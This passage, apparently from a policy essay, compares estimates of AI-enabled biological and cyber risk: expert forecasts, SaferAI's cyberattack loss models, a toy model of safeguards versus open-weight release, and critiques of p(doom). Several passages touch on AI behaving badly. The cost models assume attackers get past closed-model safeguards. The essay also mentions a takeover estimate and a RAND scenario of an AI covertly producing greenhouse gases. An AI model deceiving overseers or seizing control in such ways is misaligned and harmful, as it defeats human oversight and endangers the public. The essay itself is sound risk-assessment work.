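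The 0.85 figure combines some measures that work on their own and others that depend on each other, so it isn't an estimate of what open-weight models contribute. Screening DNA orders would hinder an attacker whichever model they used, but protecting a model against prompt attacks achieves little if the attacker can download an equally good one.

Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, even though making a live virus is much closer to having a weapon. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that the experts had trouble telling the scenarios apart.

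One of their conditions had already come true. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, although most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But in a later survey by the same institute (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), 77 experts and superforecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The comparison is imperfect because the participants and the definition of an outbreak weren't quite the same, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible. Either the first group overestimated how much a test score would matter, or the second gave it too little weight.

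Parry and colleagues also tested the participants' judgement by asking them to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. The virologists did worst despite knowing far more about the work, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

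Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently think that laboratory skill matters, but that other obstacles do too.

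### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has more past incidents to work from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to sabotage of power and water systems. They built each one as follows:

1. They choose an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware.
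2. They estimate the yearly losses without AI from incident reports and case studies, and ask a specialist to check the figures.
3. They divide the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between machines, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
4. Experts estimate how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. They also give a range for each estimate.
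5. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the loss each time, which produces a distribution of possible losses.

The calculation multiplies four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, that an attack has five steps with a 60% chance of success at each, and that a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, and the expected yearly loss is about $78 million. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the expected loss more than doubles, to about $168 million, even with no additional attackers.

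Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. They found no general pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more, and no single one of the four factors explained most of the increase in every scenario.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated estimates in the role of five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. Those eight include the attacks on infrastructure, which are the scenarios closest to a catastrophe, so the estimates for them come largely from a language model.

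SaferAI compared Claude's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 15% of the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The estimated loss is the product of four factors, so if two of Claude's factors are each 70% lower than the experts', its estimated loss is 91% lower. The experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could therefore be more than ten times Claude's.

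Oddly, AI also appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios when Claude made the estimates: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Claude had reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also tended to give narrower ranges than the figures without AI, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

These risk models assume that attackers have full use of an AI model's dangerous abilities, whether they get past a closed model's safeguards or modify an open-weight one. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access, but they left it out because determined attackers could already get past most safeguards. Without that factor, the models can't be used to compare closed with open release.

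### A small model of safeguards and lag

A simple invented example shows the effect of adding access. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and attackers with unrestricted use of it would do harm h each month. The closed model's safeguards prevent a share s of that harm. Open-weight models with the same ability appear after L months, and completed defences end the harm after D months.

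If the ability stays closed, the harm that gets past the safeguards continues for D months:

harm from closed access = D(1 − s)h

Once weights are public, attackers can also do the harm that the safeguards had been stopping. This lasts from month L to month D:

harm that opening adds = (D − L)sh

With a lag of six months and defences that take 18, the results depend heavily on the safeguards:

| Share that safeguards stop | Harm from closed access | Harm that opening adds |
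|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4h | 2.4h |
| 60% | 7.2h | 7.2h |
| 90% | 1.8h | 10.8h |

Open release adds more harm than closed access causes only if the safeguards stop more than 60% of potential harm, because weak safeguards leave little protection for it to remove. The general condition is s > D / (2D − L), where s is the share of harm the safeguards stop, D is the time defences take, and L is the lag before open release. A three-month lag lowers the threshold to about 55%, and a 12-month lag raises it to 75%. If defences take five years, as some biological defences might, the threshold with a six-month lag is about 53%.

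Measurements of the lag give a reasonable range for L, but nobody has measured s, which surely varies between attackers. A filter might stop 90% of what amateurs would do but only 20% of what a patient, state-backed group would. Open release would then account for most of the harm from amateurs, and closed access for most of the harm from the state-backed group.

Adding the two expressions gives a total of h(D − Ls). Finishing the defences a month sooner therefore reduces the total by h, while delaying open-weight models by a month reduces it by sh, which is less unless the safeguards are perfect. Open release also makes the safeguards less valuable. Improving them from 60% to 90% would reduce the total by 5.4h if the ability stayed closed, but by only 1.8h if open-weight models arrived after six months.

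The model leaves out defenders' use of open weights, which could offset some of the harm added by open release if it lets them finish sooner. To offset all of that harm, defenders would have to finish s(D − L) months sooner. With safeguards that stop 60%, this is 7.2 months out of 18, which would be a very large speedup. With safeguards that stop 20%, it is 2.4 months, which seems possible for software that updates itself.

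Loss of control doesn't fit the formula either, because filters on customers' requests wouldn't stop a loss of control that began inside a laboratory. The formula also assumes the same harm every month, but attackers might need time to learn how to use a new ability, so more of the harm would come after open-weight models arrive.

### Benchmark scores are a weak guide to harm

SaferAI's results show how difficult it can be to infer real attacks from test scores. Its two benchmarks consist of hacking puzzles and real software flaws, and neither measures the ability to deceive people. But the largest estimated increase from the AI of late 2025 was in amateur phishing, which depends on deception. That finding came from the estimator's general knowledge rather than the benchmarks, though it may well be right, since language models write convincing emails.

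In biology, the risk estimate can depend on which test is used. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without it, whereas the laboratory trial found no clear benefit. An analyst who used only the first result would expect a much larger increase in risk than one who used only the second.

Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that releasing gpt-oss would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation. His estimate had a similar problem, because he had judged the model's ability from published test results. A reader replied that the model did much worse on private and unusual tests and posed almost no risk. Greenblatt accepted that it might be much less capable than it appeared.

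A low score is also inconclusive. Zhang's thesis cites the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A risk estimate that assumes zero uplift because a test found none will be too low if the test missed some.

### Agreement between experts can mislead

A survey of many experts is less informative than it looks if they have read the same papers and share the same blind spots. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation ρ, averaging their answers is only as accurate as averaging this many independent experts:

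n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 46 experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average estimate is about as reliable as the average from two independent experts. A larger survey would barely help, because the shared errors would remain.

The published estimates aren't independent of each other either. Righetti co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and the institute helped him run a survey. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave a median of 8,000 deaths a year with AI help, compared with his estimate of 14,000. Their agreement is partly reassuring, but Murray and colleagues warn that people who review a finished model tend to stay close to its numbers. Answers in the survey about the laboratory trial also moved closer together after participants saw one another's forecasts.

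Experts don't always know how uncertain they should be. An expert who disagrees with most colleagues has some reason to give a wider range, but SaferAI found that some of its experts did this and others hardly did. One expert also gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, and had apparently overlooked the starting value.

### There is almost no record to check against

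*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) explains that biological risk is harder to estimate than cyber risk. Cyber experts can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, but sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that their historical rate is effectively zero. The paper concludes that estimates of biological risk have to rely more on experts' reasoning about attacks that have never happened.

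A record without attacks is consistent with very different levels of risk. Fifty years without such an epidemic would happen about 86% of the time if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and about 47% of the time if it were 1.5%. Events in 2028 will not show which forecast was right either, because a year without an epidemic is very likely under both. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to make the 1.5% figure 20 times less plausible relative to the 0.3% figure.

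Rare, extreme outcomes make the expected harm even harder to estimate. Suppose nine out of ten engineered epidemics would kill one million people each and the tenth would kill 100 million. The average is 10.9 million, and the rare case accounts for 92% of it. If the rare case were one in 20 instead, the average would fall to about six million. Two experts who disagreed only about how often the rare case occurs could therefore give averages that differ by almost a factor of two.

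Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own work. They asked experts for averages and ranges, but people have poor intuitions about extreme losses. They suggest modelling the extremes separately and reporting the chance that losses exceed a given amount. That would suit catastrophic risk better than an average loss, which can be the same for a thousand small ransomware attacks as for one power grid collapse.

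### Is an unreliable number better than none?

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal are sceptical of "p(doom)", a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental disaster, and they want people to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the useful remedies are less new than either side of the debate expects.

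Their main example is a 2025 RAND study of human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing enough powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. The objection is fair, because RAND assumes the AI has great industrial power in one scenario but not in the other.

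The critics don't discuss the estimates by Greenblatt, Righetti or SaferAI. Their objection applies less to Righetti and SaferAI, who set out the route to harm step by step, as the critics want. It applies much more to Greenblatt's 30% chance of a takeover, because he gives no chain of steps that a reader could check.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, and often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency. It called for a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a reliable way to test that account. Righetti's model and the laboratory trial have since partly met both needs, but neither tests whether more people would attempt an attack.

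The modellers don't appear to have answered Breakthrough Journal, but Murray and colleagues had already defended publishing uncertain numbers. They argue that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree and correct the estimate, which is much harder with words such as "substantial". They add that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first.

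Rating risk without numbers still involves guesswork. A developer who uses Tse and colleagues' guidelines to put a model in the green, yellow or red zone must judge how many people might misuse it and how much harm society can absorb. If the developer never states those judgements as numbers, outsiders will find it harder to spot mistakes in them.

A government can use even a very wide range of estimates if a policy would be justified at the low end. The bottom of Righetti's range with AI help is 1,200 expected deaths a year. If requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders would be worth the cost at that level, the government doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 14,000 or 305,000. A ban on open release is harder to judge this way, because the estimates don't show how many of those deaths it would prevent.
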